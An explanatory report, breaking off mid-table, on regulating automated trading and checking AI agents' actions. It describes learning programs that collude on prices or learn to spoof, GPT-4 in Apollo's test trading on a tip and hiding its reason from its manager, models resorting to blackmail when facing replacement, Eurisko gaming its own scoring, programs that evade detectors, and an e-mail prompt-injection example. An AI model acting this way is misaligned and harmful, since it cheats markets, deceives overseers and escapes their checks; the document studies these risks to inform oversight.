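The CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading* (Regulation AT, 2015) would have applied to US futures exchanges, where automated systems took part in more than 60 percent of trading. It would have required the trading firm, its broker and the exchange each to apply pre-trade controls, including limits on the price and size of orders and on how often a program could send them. Each firm would also have reported the settings of its limits to the exchanges every year.

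Firms would have had to test every change to their code before using it, run regular stress tests, and give trained staff the job of monitoring their programs and the authority to switch them off. The CFTC thought these rules might make accidents like Knight Capital's less likely. Some firms that traded only with their own money would have had to register with the agency for the first time.

The code requirement caused the most trouble. Each firm would have had to keep a copy of all the code it used in live trading, and a record of who made each material change, when and why. This material would have fallen under the agency's general record-keeping rule, which, as LexBlog explained, opens records to any representative of the CFTC or the Department of Justice and requires firms to produce them promptly. At the time, the government needed a subpoena to get the code and change records. DTN's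 *CFTC Proposes Automated Trading Rule* (2015) quotes CFTC commissioner Christopher Giancarlo as saying he knew of no other industry where the government had "such easy access to a firm's intellectual property and future business strategies". He still joined the other commissioners in voting to publish the proposal for comment.

### What the agency hoped to learn from code

The CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading* (2016), a revised version of the proposal, explains that the agency wanted access to code so that it could investigate and respond to events such as market disruptions. Suppose a program cancels all its orders a few seconds before a crash. It may have been designed to withdraw when prices fall quickly, or its data feed may have failed. The order records could be identical in both cases, but a regulator would want to respond differently to each.

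Order records show what a program did in the conditions that arose, while code can also show what it would have done in other conditions. An overseer with this information could solve the problem of the two rooms and the coin toss, in which a shield has no information about what the agent would have done in the other room. The programmer's testimony at Coscia's trial supplied this kind of information.

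Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, called the code provisions the most important part of the proposal. Without them, it argued, regulators faced "the impossible task of reconstructing manipulative algorithms from market data alone". "Impossible" is too strong, since Sarao's habit of adding one contract to an order was visible in the exchange's records. But a condition in the code that is rarely triggered leaves little or no trace in such records, and many different programs could have produced the same records.

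### The revised procedure of 2016

After 54 comment letters and a public meeting, the CFTC took code out of its general record-keeping rule. Its staff would instead have needed a vote of the commissioners each time they wanted to read a firm's code. The commissioners could have approved a subpoena, typically to investigate a suspected violation, or a "special call". The agency's market oversight division could have used a special call after unusual trading, even if it did not suspect anyone of a violation.

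The revision also added a volume threshold that would have limited the proposal to about 120 firms, whereas some commenters had estimated that the first version would force thousands to register. It would have allowed a firm to have its broker run its pre-trade controls.

Firms would have kept their code, change records and activity logs for five years. That might not have been long enough to trace a fault like Knight's, which began with a code change seven years before the accident.

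### Trade secrets and subpoenas

A competitor who obtained a trading firm's code could copy its strategy or trade against it. Giancarlo (2016), in *Statement of Dissent by Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo Regarding Supplemental Notice*, doubted that the government could keep such code safe. Hackers had taken 21.5 million personnel records from one federal agency, and a former employee of a banking regulator had downloaded thousands of files onto two thumb drives that he later could not find. The CFTC's servers had crashed in an attack a few hours after the commission announced it would go ahead with the revision.

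The CFTC replied that it had never intended to collect all firms' code in one place or to read it routinely. It could inspect code at the firm's offices, or on computers with no network connection. Giancarlo wanted the same precautions but pointed out that the rule did not require them. A few more sentences in the rule could have required them and removed most of the danger from hackers. The precautions would have done less about an employee who remembered a strategy and later joined a competitor, although disclosing trade secrets was already a crime.

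Giancarlo objected mainly on legal grounds. The owner of the code can challenge a subpoena before handing anything over, for example by arguing that it is too broad, but had no such opportunity with a special call. Nothing in the rule stopped the oversight staff from passing the code to the enforcement division. Giancarlo expected a constitutional challenge, but no court had to decide the question.

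He also argued that the special call was unnecessary because it was no faster than a subpoena, since both required a vote of the commissioners. This is a good argument against the special call, but in making it he conceded that the agency may sometimes need to read code. The CFTC's best answer was that it normally used subpoenas to investigate violations, and it might want to understand a crash in which nobody had broken the law.

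A subpoena is also of little use if the firm has already overwritten the code. Some of the industry accepted this point. MFA, which represents hedge funds, opposed a "repository" but supported a duty to preserve code and track material changes to it. The agency could have imposed only that duty and continued to rely on subpoenas.

### Whether the CFTC could have understood the code

Several commenters thought that regulators would be unable to understand the code or that the CFTC lacked the resources to study it. This was a reasonable worry about reading a firm's entire system, but investigators often have a narrower question. To find out why a program cancelled an order, they can search for the instruction that cancels orders and work back to the conditions that trigger it. The CFTC could also have hired specialists, and AI models that can read and explain large programs have since made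 the objection much weaker.

Trading Technologies, which sells trading software, argued that the CFTC could understand how technology works without seeing its code, and that the testing rules should focus on a program's output. Testing reveals faults that appear under conditions the tester thinks to try, but if a program misbehaves only when two rare events coincide, someone reading the code may find the fault more easily.

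Other participants said, correctly, that code reveals little without the data and settings a program was using. For example, a program might cancel an order when fewer than *N* contracts are ahead of it in the queue. If *N* is 0, this never happens, and the order waits its turn. With the same code but *N* set to 200, the program cancels the order whenever it gets close to trading, as a spoofer would.

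The CFTC responded by adding settings to its definition of source code and requiring firms to keep their activity logs. In the example, an investigator could then have looked up the value of *N* and checked it against the program's recorded actions. But firms had to keep only the logs they produced in the ordinary course of business, so a firm with something to hide could have chosen not to produce any.

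Many firms also used software from outside suppliers, who refused to show them the code. The revision let these firms rely partly on the suppliers' certifications, but a firm would still have been responsible if its supplier refused to give the CFTC the code. The hedge fund association AIMA had warned that suppliers might stop serving such firms. This problem was harder to fix than the risk of theft, because the firms could not carry out the duty on their own.

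### The withdrawal and the Risk Principles

The commissioners voted 3–2 in June 2020 to withdraw Regulation AT. The CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020) rejects detailed lists of required controls, registration of more classes of traders, and any duty to hand over code without a subpoena. Chairman Heath Tarbert argued that the proposal would have frozen a list of controls drawn up in 2015 while trading continued to change. Brian Quintenz called the code provisions a "likely unconstitutional" overreach.

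Rostin Behnam and Dan Berkovitz voted against the withdrawal. Berkovitz conceded that parts of the proposal "may have been a bridge too far" but wanted the agency to keep working from the rest. Behnam argued that objections to a few provisions were no reason to discard the others, and that withdrawing a proposal the commissioners had issued unanimously set a dangerous precedent.

In December 2020 the commissioners adopted the Electronic Trading Risk Principles by 4–1, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2020). As the CFTC (2020) announced, an exchange must:

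- have rules for its traders to prevent, detect and mitigate disruptions from electronic trading;
- apply pre-trade controls to every electronic order;
- promptly tell the CFTC about any significant disruption.

The exchange's rules and controls must be "reasonably designed", but the exchange chooses them and sets the thresholds. Greenberg Traurig's *CFTC Cancels and Replaces Proposed Regulation AT* (2020), a law firm's summary of the draft, adds that an exchange would not automatically be liable if a disruption happened anyway. Trading firms must follow the exchange's rules, but the principles do not directly require them to test their programs or preserve their code.

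The farm policy group IATP feared that exchanges competing for business would loosen their controls. Joseph Cisewski of Better Markets called the new rules "largely redundant measures masquerading as meaningful action" (Markets Media, *FIA Praises CFTC for Electronic Trading and Bankruptcy Rules*). Berkovitz voted for the rules. He considered them a limited first step and thought the duty to have rules for traders might be the most useful part (Berkovitz, 2020, *Statement of Commissioner Dan M. Berkovitz Regarding Risk Principles for Electronic Trading*).

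Behnam was the only commissioner to vote against the final rules, which he thought just wrote existing practice into law. He also complained in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rostin Behnam Regarding Electronic Trading Risk Principles* (Behnam, 2020) that the CFTC had missed a chance to find out whether automatic controls of a kind discussed in Regulation AT work. On 20 April 2020 the price of a US crude oil future fell by more than $39 in 20 minutes and ended the day below zero. The fall triggered controls of this kind, but the agency withdrew Regulation AT before its staff had any real chance to study how they had performed.

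### Why the withdrawal is weak evidence for output rules

The CFTC gave up easier access to trading code because of the legal objections, the cost to firms, and the industry's distrust of how the agency would handle their secrets. It did not conclude that order records gave it all the information it needed, and it kept the power to obtain code by subpoena, so it never chose to rely on outputs alone.

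Controlling some of the risks that Regulation AT was meant to address probably doesn't require reading trading code. For example, an exchange can enforce a limit on messages just by counting them. In September and October 2019, the amount of data generated by trading in one interest rate future rose tenfold, and the exchange responded by raising its penalties for excessive messages and disconnecting repeat offenders.

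Quintenz argued that firms and exchanges already had good reasons to control the risks of electronic trading. That is plausible for an accident like Knight's, which hurt the firm itself, but much less so for spoofing, where the firm profits from harming others. The Risk Principles concern disruptions, so they do little to replace what regulators might have learned about manipulation from reading code.

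The industry also helped shape the outcome. FIA's *CFTC withdraws Reg AT, advances supplemental electronic trading proposal* (2020) describes the draft principles as based on extensive discussions with the association's members and other market participants. Those firms understood the practical problems best, but they also had the most to lose from letting a regulator read their code.

### Reading code and interpreting a neural network

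The people who argued over Regulation AT mostly assumed that trading programs followed rules written by a person. In such a program, the condition for cancelling an order may be a single line of code. In a trained neural network, the code mainly multiplies and adds numbers, and the network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers adjusted during training. Even a small network with 50 inputs, two layers of 100 units and one output has 15,100 connection weights. Usually no single weight contains the rule for cancelling, and changing one can affect how the network responds to many different market conditions.

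The CFTC's 2016 definition of source code included parameters, so it would probably have covered these weights. But an investigator could not work out how the network makes decisions just by reading them. Researchers can search for patterns of activity inside a network that represent something meaningful, such as how close an order is to trading. Finding such a pattern does not prove that the network uses it to decide when to cancel, and the network's decisions may still depend on the queue even if researchers find no pattern. Some AI agents also write out a chain of thought, which is far easier to read but may not reflect how the agent decided.

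The change records would have been less informative too. A programmer can explain why they altered a line of code, but retraining can alter every weight at once, and nobody can give a separate reason for each change. An investigator would probably learn more from the training data and the measure of success used in training.

For a neural network, the most valuable part of Regulation AT might have been the duty to preserve records. An investigator can test a network for spoofing by replaying its decision in an altered market, but only with the exact weights and a record of what the network observed. The test would be impossible if the firm had replaced the weights without keeping a copy.

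### The agency's work on AI in 2026

In March 2026 the CFTC set up an Innovation Task Force whose work includes rules for AI and autonomous systems, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC to Examine Super Intelligence Trading Agents at Oct. 28 Forum* (2026). The task force held a public forum in October, with one session on how advanced AI might change futures markets and another on agents that trade on someone's behalf. The agenda included the question of which CFTC requirements might apply to such agents, but no regulatory decision.

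CFTC chairman Michael Selig promised a "grounded" approach and asked the industry for advice, according to Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance*. He also raised the question of who is accountable for what a trading agent does, EconoTimes' *CFTC Chair Selig Raises Accountability Questions for Crypto-Trading Agents* (2026) reports.

The CFTC is also building AI to police markets, according to Law360's *CFTC's Selig Says Agency Is Building AI To Police Markets*. Similar tools might help its staff study trading programs, but the agency would still need a subpoena to get a firm's code unless the firm volunteered it.

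## Trading and pricing programs that learned harmful strategies unprompted

Kerviel, Coscia and Sarao each intended to deceive someone, but learning programs have developed harmful strategies, including spoofing, when their designers asked only for profit.

### Eurisko and the changing rules

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, wrote Eurisko, a program that searched for good designs and for rules of thumb for finding them. In 1981 he used it to enter a national tournament of Traveller, a futuristic naval war game in which players design fleets on a fixed budget. Most entrants brought about 20 large ships with huge guns. Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with many small weapons, and it won easily. The organizers changed the rules to eliminate its designs, for example by banning repairs to damaged ships. In 1982 Eurisko designed a different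 fleet and won again.

According to Lenat's account, *EURISKO* (1983), the program found loopholes in the game rather than principles of naval warfare. For instance, a hit on a ship's crew cut the crew to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, which made the first hit harmless. Lenat claimed 60 percent of the credit for the 1981 win. He checked the program's work after about every 12 hours of computing, discarding rules of thumb he thought wrong and rewarding those he liked. Few people saw Eurisko run at the time. White_Flame reports in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO (+Traveller?) found in public archives* that the code turned up in 2023, after Lenat's death, and that another user has since run it.

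Eurisko's 1982 fleet consisted mostly of very fast ships with no armour, almost the opposite of its 1981 fleet. A comment on *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, a forum post, cites Eurisko as a real case of an AI finding a nearby strategy after a patch, but "nearby" is not quite right for fleets this different. More general knowledge survived the rule changes, such as the rule of thumb that the best design is nearly, but not quite, extreme. Lenat told the journalist George Johnson (1984), for *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, that the organizers announced the final 1982 rules only a week or so before the event, which would not have given the program enough time in the first year. The organizers then said they would end the tournaments if he won again, and he stopped entering.

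Eurisko also found a loophole in Lenat's scoring. The program rated its rules of thumb by their usefulness, and one rule earned nearly the top rating by listing itself as a discoverer of any valuable idea. Eurisko's rules could modify any ordinary safeguard in its code, so Lenat put a small part of the code where the rest of the system could not change it. The records used to enforce a trading program's position limit need the same protection.

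### Pricing programs that learned to punish undercutting

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually comes to favour the actions that have paid best. Q-learning, a simple version, keeps a table with an entry for every action in every situation. Each entry estimates the total reward that will follow, with later rewards counting for less. Suppose the program takes action *a* in situation *s*, receives reward π and reaches situation *s′*. It then replaces the entry *Q*(*s*, *a*) with

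(1 − α) *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α[π + δ max *Q*(*s′*, *a′*)],

where the maximum is over the actions *a′* available next. The number α sets how quickly new experience replaces old, and δ sets how much the program values the future. The program also chooses some actions at random, so that it tries everything.

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) studied two such programs competing as sellers in a simulated market. In each round, each program chose one of 15 prices, from slightly below the competitive level to slightly above what a monopolist would charge. Its only input was the two prices from the previous round, so there were 225 possible situations and its table had 3,375 entries, one for each price in each situation. The programs could not communicate, started with no information about the market and were not instructed to cooperate.

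In nearly all the sessions, the programs settled into stable behaviour, which took about 850,000 rounds on average in a typical setting. They then charged more than the competitive price. On a scale where 0 is the competitive profit and 1 is the profit of a perfect cartel, their profits averaged between 0.7 and 0.9, depending on how fast they learned and how much they experimented.

High prices do not prove collusion, because a badly trained program might not have learned that a lower price would earn more. Calvano and colleagues therefore tested whether the programs were keeping prices high by threatening to punish each other. Programs with no memory, which cannot punish, priced almost competitively, as did programs that gave little weight to future profits. When that weight, δ, fell from 0.95 to 0.35, the programs' profit gain over competitive pricing fell from over 80 percent of a cartel's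 gain to 16 percent, and the limited choice of prices could account for about 12 of those 16 points.

The most direct test made one program undercut the other's price. The rival cut its price in response, and after a limited period of punishment, both prices gradually returned to their earlier level.

This keeps prices high by making price cuts unprofitable. When both firms in this market charge the monopoly price, about 1.92 against a cost of 1, each earns 0.34 a round. A firm that cuts its price to 1.66 earns 0.41 that round, a gain of 0.07. If the rival responds with competitive pricing, both firms charge about 1.47 and earn 0.22, so each round of punishment costs the firm 0.11. One round of punishment therefore outweighs the gain, unless the program heavily discounts future profits.

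Checking each price separately would reveal no violation, since a firm may lawfully choose any of these prices by itself. Searching for identical prices would not work well either. In the setting that Calvano and colleagues studied most closely, the two programs settled on the same constant price in only 28 percent of sessions. In the others, their prices differed, moved in cycles, or both. A price cap could limit the harm, but a regulator would need to know the firms' costs and demand to set it.

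Forcing one program to undercut the other reveals the strategy from outputs alone, but the test requires control of one of the programs. Inspecting the programs themselves would have been unusually easy here, because a program's finished table shows what it will charge after any pair of prices. Even with that evidence, a regulator might have no case because, as Calvano and colleagues point out, antitrust policy typically targets explicit agreements, and these programs never made one.

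### Language models that set prices

Language models can reach high prices with far less practice. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) reports that Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer say they were the first to test this experimentally. According to *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), the early work found that the models raised prices quickly, without communicating or being told anything about coordination. It also found that small, seemingly innocent changes to the prompt affected how far prices rose, and that the models' written plans included concerns about price wars.

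In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) tested nine models in a market like Calvano's, with copies of the same model competing for 300 rounds. The table uses the same scale, on which 0 is the competitive profit and 1 is the cartel profit.

| Model | Two firms | Three firms |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.27 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | 0.10 |
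| Llama-3.1 8B | −2.20 | −1.57 |

The exact figures deserve little weight because each model had only six runs with three firms, and the results varied widely. Sonnet's three runs under one of the prompts averaged 0.41 with a standard deviation of 0.69. The strongest models tested date from 2025. Lee and Park measured profits without forcing a price cut, so their results do not show whether the models would have punished one. Most of the smaller models earned less than the competitive profit, so at least some models were clearly bad at maximizing profit.

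Each model wrote out its reasoning before choosing a price. Lee and Park conclude that reading this chain of thought cannot be the only safeguard, and that regulators should rely mainly on auditing prices. However, when the Claude models priced cooperatively, they generally wrote that they meant to, and Lee and Park accept that a regulator could have identified the coordination from the reasoning alone. A monitor that looked only for misleading reasoning could miss collusion by a model that describes its intentions accurately.

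Unlike a Q-learning program, a language model can follow a written instruction not to collude. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that such an instruction pushed prices down to between $1.03 and $1.05, close to cost and below the competitive level. Collusion also weakened when the competing agents differed. But a firm that told its agent not to collude would earn almost nothing, so few firms would do so unless required to by a rule on agents' instructions rather than their outputs.

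### Traders that learned to hold back

Traders who have the same private information can gain from restraint, much as sellers can. Suppose two programs know that a share is worth $1 more than its price, and every 120 shares they buy between them raise the price they both pay by one cent. If they compete, each buys 4,000 shares, the price rises by 67 cents and each earns $1,333. If each buys only 3,000, the price rises by 50 cents and each earns $1,500. When they buy less, the market price reflects less of what they know.

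Dou, Goldstein and Ji simulated a market with learning programs that had private information. Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, described their results in a speech, *Monsters in the deep?* (2024). In some conditions the programs earned almost as much as a full cartel, although nobody had designed them to collude. They reached these profits in two ways, depending on how much random trading disturbed the price.

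When there was little random trading, the programs learned price-trigger strategies, in which each program held back until the price suggested that another was not holding back. In the example, a program that bought 4,500 shares instead of 3,000 would raise the price by 62.5 cents instead of 50. The other program could then trade aggressively, which would wipe out the benefit of cheating.

With a lot of random trading, the programs can't tell from the price who bought too much, so this kind of threat is hard to sustain. They still earned collusive profits because they had learned to be too cautious. A plausible explanation is that large orders sometimes lose money by chance, and after a few bad losses, a program may stop placing them before it discovers that they are profitable on average.

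A rule on single orders would detect neither kind of restraint. The programs place smaller orders than they would under competition, so a size limit would not reject them, and no rule can block the orders they hold back. Under a price-trigger strategy, the largest orders would come during the punishment, when the programs are competing hardest.

An overseer could distinguish programs with a price-trigger strategy from overly cautious ones by making one program buy more. Programs with a price-trigger strategy would retaliate, while overly cautious ones would carry on as before. The difference could matter for deciding whether anyone had colluded, but not to other investors. In the simulations, according to Hall, the collusive behaviour made prices less informative and the market less liquid.

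### Programs that learned to spoof

*The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025) describes two sets of simulations in which trading programs learned to spoof. In one, a program that generated orders learned to spoof and to disguise its spoofing as ordinary market making. In the other, a reinforcement learning program whose only task was to maximize profit discovered spoofing by itself, as long as it could place and cancel orders. The second is the clearer example of unprompted misconduct, though the American offence requires an intent to cancel. Forbidding cancellations would prevent spoofing, but also honest market making.

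Researchers reduced the spoofing in both cases by changing the training. They trained the order generator against a second program designed to detect spoofing, and eventually the generator could avoid detection only by not spoofing. For the profit-maximizing trader, they added feedback that discouraged sequences of actions resembling known spoofing strategies, which made spoofing much less common.

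These results are encouraging for output rules because the feedback came from patterns of orders, not from inspecting the network. But a program trained this way learns to avoid whatever the detector flags. If the detector flags only familiar forms of spoofing, a new form might earn a profit without triggering it. Société Générale's search for other rogue traders had a similar weakness because it looked for Kerviel's methods.

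### The language model that traded on a tip

In 2023 Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, had GPT-4 manage a simulated stock portfolio for a financial firm. OpenAI had trained the model to be helpful, harmless and honest. Manabat's law review note *Artificial Insider* (2026) describes how the researchers put the model under pressure. A manager e-mailed that the company was doing badly and needed better results. The model searched for promising low- or medium-risk trades and found none. Another employee then predicted a market downturn.

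A colleague passed on inside information, such as news of an unannounced merger, and warned that trading on it was not allowed. In some runs the model made the trade anyway. It then had to report to its manager and could conceal its real reason for the trade. In some runs it kept up the deception when questioned directly.

The order was an ordinary share purchase that an honest trader might also have made, but in its private reasoning the model usually described the trade as unethical or illegal and weighed the risks before going ahead. That reasoning would have shown a reader the basis for the trade. Someone who relied on the model's report might have been deceived, as Société Générale's staff were when they asked Kerviel about his positions.

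The tip arrived as a message, so a firm that kept the agent's incoming messages could also have detected the insider trade by comparing them with the agent's trades, without reading any reasoning. Apollo's researchers knew which stock to watch because they had supplied the tip, but a real compliance department would have to search every message for information that might be confidential. It would also miss a tip that arrived through a channel it did not record.

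Apollo designed the experiment to provoke misconduct, and even then the misconduct was inconsistent. The result therefore shows that GPT-4 could misbehave but does not measure how often trading agents do. In 2025, the AI developer Anthropic tested 16 models in a fictional company. Most resorted to blackmail at high rates when they faced replacement or a conflict over goals, and many leaked confidential information at least some of the time. But Anthropic had written the prompts to imply that harmful action was the only way to protect the model's goals. According to Manabat, there were no known cases of AI misalignment causing insider trading outside the laboratory.

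Other work since 2023 makes it less safe to rely on a model's written reasoning. According to Lee and Park, Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that when reasoning models used a hint, they mentioned it less than 20 percent of the time. A model could similarly trade on a tip about a merger but write a plausible analysis of the company's accounts. An overseer would then see neither an unusual order nor an incriminating explanation.

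### Whether the results carry over to live markets

Nearly all this evidence comes from simulations, and real markets are more complicated. In Calvano's basic market, two identical firms faced steady demand and had full knowledge of past prices. Calvano and colleagues still found substantial collusion when they made the firms unequal, added uncertainty or increased the number of firms to three or four, but it became weaker as the number grew. A heavily traded stock has many more competing traders, so the pricing results are a better guide to markets with a few sellers.

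The length of training is a serious objection to the Q-learning results. A program that changed its price once a minute would need about 590 days to complete 850,000 rounds, although prices in the simulations began to rise much earlier. A program that changed its price every second would need only about ten days, but real costs and competitors could change in that time. A firm could instead train its program in a simulation, but the program might then meet rivals that had learned different responses.

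This objection mostly doesn't apply to language models. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* reports one run in which two models of different sizes settled on stable prices within 445 rounds.

According to Lee and Park, Assad and colleagues found that profit margins rose at German petrol stations after the stations adopted algorithmic pricing. This evidence from a real market fits the simulations, but we can't tell from higher margins whether the programs had learned to punish price cuts.

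In financial markets, the doubt is partly about which programs firms use. In 2024 Hall stressed that he was describing possible future risks, not anything he could see in the market. He cited a Dutch survey in which trading firms mostly used simple statistical models for prediction, though most considered reinforcement learning promising. Even the AI-generated signals that ESMA described in 2026 went through conventional software, which gives a program less opportunity to discover spoofing than if it placed and cancelled orders itself.

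The lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring. Collusion is hard to detect from market outcomes, and firms seldom disclose how their pricing software works. A program that bought fewer shares than it would under competition would not trigger the usual surveillance alerts.

### Proposals for training, testing and oversight

Before Hall's speech, the legal scholars Azzutti, Ringe and Stiehl had argued in *The Regulation of AI Trading from an AI Life Cycle Perspective* that AI trading systems might manipulate markets or collude regardless of human intent, and that existing safeguards were inadequate. They proposed rules that apply before and after a firm deploys a system and are stricter for riskier uses.

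Hall was most concerned about an imagined trading program he called Flo, which earns money by predicting what other traders will do. Flo might learn that unstable markets offer the largest profits, and so act to make a shock worse. This incentive might have no visible effect on an ordinary day, so a firm could watch Flo's orders for years and learn nothing about how it would trade in a crash.

Hall proposed that firms train such programs extensively, test them in simulated markets alongside other learning programs, and set closely monitored limits on their risk and losses. He said human managers should watch for erratic trading, have a kill switch and remain responsible for the results. He also suggested training the programs on the regulator's rule book, much as Anthropic trains a model to respect a written "constitution". Since further training can erase earlier lessons, firms would have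 to keep reinforcing the rules.

Hall wanted stress tests that search for hidden tendencies to amplify shocks, as well as checking whether a program loses money in a crisis. The tests would continue after deployment in case the program changed. They suit Flo well because they aim to create the rare conditions in which its harmful strategy would appear. They work less well on a program that recognizes the test, and Hall also wanted evidence that a program valued compliance itself "rather than just not getting caught".

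He mentioned a simpler but less flexible option that firms already used, in which neural networks search for trading signals and more predictable software handles the orders.

Kurshan and colleagues propose four layers of oversight, some of which could use AI agents. The layers would apply to spoofing roughly as follows.

| Layer | Who runs it | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Module beside each trading program | The firm | Discourage or stop suspicious orders within milliseconds |
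| Firm-wide monitoring | The firm | Combine the orders of all its programs to find spoofing spread among them |
| Market-wide monitoring | Regulators | Search data from many firms for patterns and effects on prices |
| Audit | Independent auditors | Provide an outside check on the system |

The wider layers address a weakness of checks on single programs. Two programs could divide a spoofing strategy, with one placing the false orders and the other making the profitable trades, and neither program's record would show the whole pattern. Market-wide monitoring would also have helped against Sarao, who used four brokers. But Kurshan and colleagues want regulators to receive anonymized data, and a regulator could not combine a trader's records from different firms unless the trader had the same code name at each one.

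The framework is still only a design. Its spoofing case study describes where the detectors from earlier simulations might fit, but does not test the layers together. Kurshan and colleagues suggest using versions of the same detectors to both train and monitor trading programs, which would make the monitoring less independent. A program that has learned to pass one detector will probably pass a close copy, even if it still spoofs. A firm could reduce this risk by keeping a separately designed detector that it never uses in training.

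## AI agents whose actions are checked before they run

The layered oversight that Kurshan and colleagues proposed for trading programs is only a design, but companies already run checks on AI agents that write software and handle customers' requests. A language model by itself only produces text. To act, it writes a tool call, a short structured message that names a tool and the values to use, such as "cancel reservation" and a booking number. A program around the model, called the harness, runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model receives next. The model then writes another call or reports that it has finished.

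A tool call can be stopped at several points before it runs. The harness can hold the call while a checker reviews it. The tool can apply its own rules, as a financial exchange does to incoming orders. A check can also sit in a network gateway between the harness and outside services, or in the computer's operating system. The checker may be a few lines of code or a second language model. In either case, it applies an output rule if it has no access to the agent's reasoning.

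### One cancellation through a gate

The benchmark τ²-bench tests agents on simulated customer service. In its airline tasks, the agent has a written policy and tools for changing a database of bookings. The tools carry out any well-formed call, even one the policy forbids. An agent that wrongly cancels a booking therefore gets no error message and may report success. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) found in *Reason Less, Verify More* that 78 percent of the failures they observed with GPT-4o mini, a cheap model from 2024, left the database wrong without any tool reporting an error.

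They added gates, which are short programs that read a proposed call and the current database and then allow or reject the call. Suppose the policy lets customers cancel only if they booked within the last 24 hours or have insurance (the real policy has more conditions). A customer with no insurance claims to have booked this morning, and the agent writes a call to cancel. The harness holds the call and runs the gate, which looks up the booking and finds that the customer made it four days ago. The gate rejects the call, so the database doesn't change. The agent receives the reason for the rejection instead of the tool's usual result and can then explain the policy to the customer.

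What the customer says can't influence the gate, because the gate checks only the call and the database. In one of the benchmark's tasks, a customer gives false information to get a forbidden cancellation. Agents with the gate handled this task correctly in 16 out of 16 attempts, while agents without it did so in at most 1 out of 16.

### Blocking forbidden actions can raise success

With four gates in place, GPT-4o mini's success rate on the 50 airline tasks rose from 29.6 to 42.0 percent. When Reddy and colleagues repeated the experiment with three times as many attempts, the rate rose from 30.8 to 43.1 percent. A task counts as a success only if the database is right at the end. A forbidden change can make that impossible, so blocking it gives the agent another chance to complete the task.

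The improvement came mainly from the 26 tasks in which a gate rejected something, where the success rate rose from 13.8 to 33.1 percent. In the other 24 tasks, the success rate rose from 46.7 to 51.7 percent, which could be chance. The agent also became more consistent, with the probability that it would succeed at a task all five times rising from 8 to 26 percent.

The gates varied widely in quality. Reddy and colleagues audited them by counting a rejection as correct if the benchmark's reference solution did not include the rejected call.

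| Gate | Calls rejected | Correct rejections |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel only eligible bookings | 161 | 161 |
| Read a record before changing it | 90 | 70 |
| Follow the baggage allowance | 42 | 2 |
| Never change the number of passengers | 9 | 9 |

The cancellation gate produced almost all of the improvement. The baggage gate was nearly always wrong, and because it is a fixed rule, it will make the same mistake every time. Even a correct rejection doesn't help an agent that has no other plan. In one task, the same gate kept blocking the agent, which failed all five attempts.

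The experiment has other limits. Reddy and colleagues wrote the gates from the same policy that the tasks test and did not try the gates on new tasks. Some of the improvement may have come from the explanation given with each rejection, not from the block. In a retail setting where the tools already enforced their own rules, gates did not help. With GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, success rose from 61.2 to 71.6 percent, but Reddy and colleagues did not repeat that test. In 43 of 250 attempts, the model still proposed calls that the gates rejected.

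They also chose to let a call through when a gate crashes. In an experiment, this avoids blocking good calls by accident. On a live system, it would be the same kind of gap as the missing index price at Citigroup, where a failed data feed left a warning without a value.

### Rules about where a value came from

Some rules depend on facts that are harder to look up than a booking's date, which is in a database. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) presents a gate against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that an agent will read, such as a web page or e-mail.

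Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize the week's e-mails and send the summary to a colleague. One of the e-mails contains a planted instruction to send the user's files to an outside address, and the agent proposes a call that would do so. ActGov holds the call and describes it using a fixed set of records, including these:

| Record | Value here | How ActGov fills it in |
|---|---|---|
| Does the task allow this tool? | Yes | Code looks it up |
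| Does the call send data out? | Yes | Code looks it up |
| Where did the address come from? | An untrusted e-mail | A language model picks from a fixed list |
| Is the destination trusted? | No | Code combines other records |

Ordinary code then compares the records with the rules. The task allows the agent to send e-mail, but another rule forbids sending data out based on untrusted content, so ActGov blocks the call. It would allow a call that sent the summary to the address the user gave. For uncertain cases, a rule can require another step first, such as the user's approval.

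A language model drafts these rules before the system goes into use. A program called a solver then searches for any combination of record values that the rules would permit but a stated security requirement forbids. There are finitely many combinations, so the solver can show that no such combination exists. Administrators review the rules, and after that neither the agent nor an attacker can change them.

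This guarantee does not ensure that the records are accurate. If the language model wrongly records that the outside address came from the user, ActGov may allow the call, even though the solver's result is correct for the records it was given. The position limit had the same weakness, since its proof depended on the gate counting open orders accurately. Zhang and colleagues also assume that nothing can have an outside effect without passing through the gate, an assumption the position limit's proof needed too.

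The solver can't check whether the stated requirements match what people meant. Dantas and colleagues report that on one benchmark, language models' translations of ordinary English into a formal planning language were grammatically valid 96.1 percent of the time, but even the best model captured the right meaning in only 34.2 percent of cases.

### Where the 94 percent figure comes from

In their survey, Dantas and colleagues highlight a much less encouraging study, in which a checker blocked up to 94 percent of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both safely and correctly. They attribute this to the agents finding other unsafe routes. That would make the study a clear example of the nearest unblocked strategy, but the original paper doesn't support this explanation well.

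In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) tested two small models in 2,970 simulated conversations, using airline and retail tasks from an earlier version of the same benchmark. They checked each proposed action with the same language model as the agent, rather than with a fixed rule. In one version, the checker also had the company's policy. If it rejected three proposals in a row, the harness let the last one through, but this happened in only 28 conversations.

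| Model and tasks | Completed, no checker | Completed safely, no checker | Completed, checker with policy | Completed safely, checker with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
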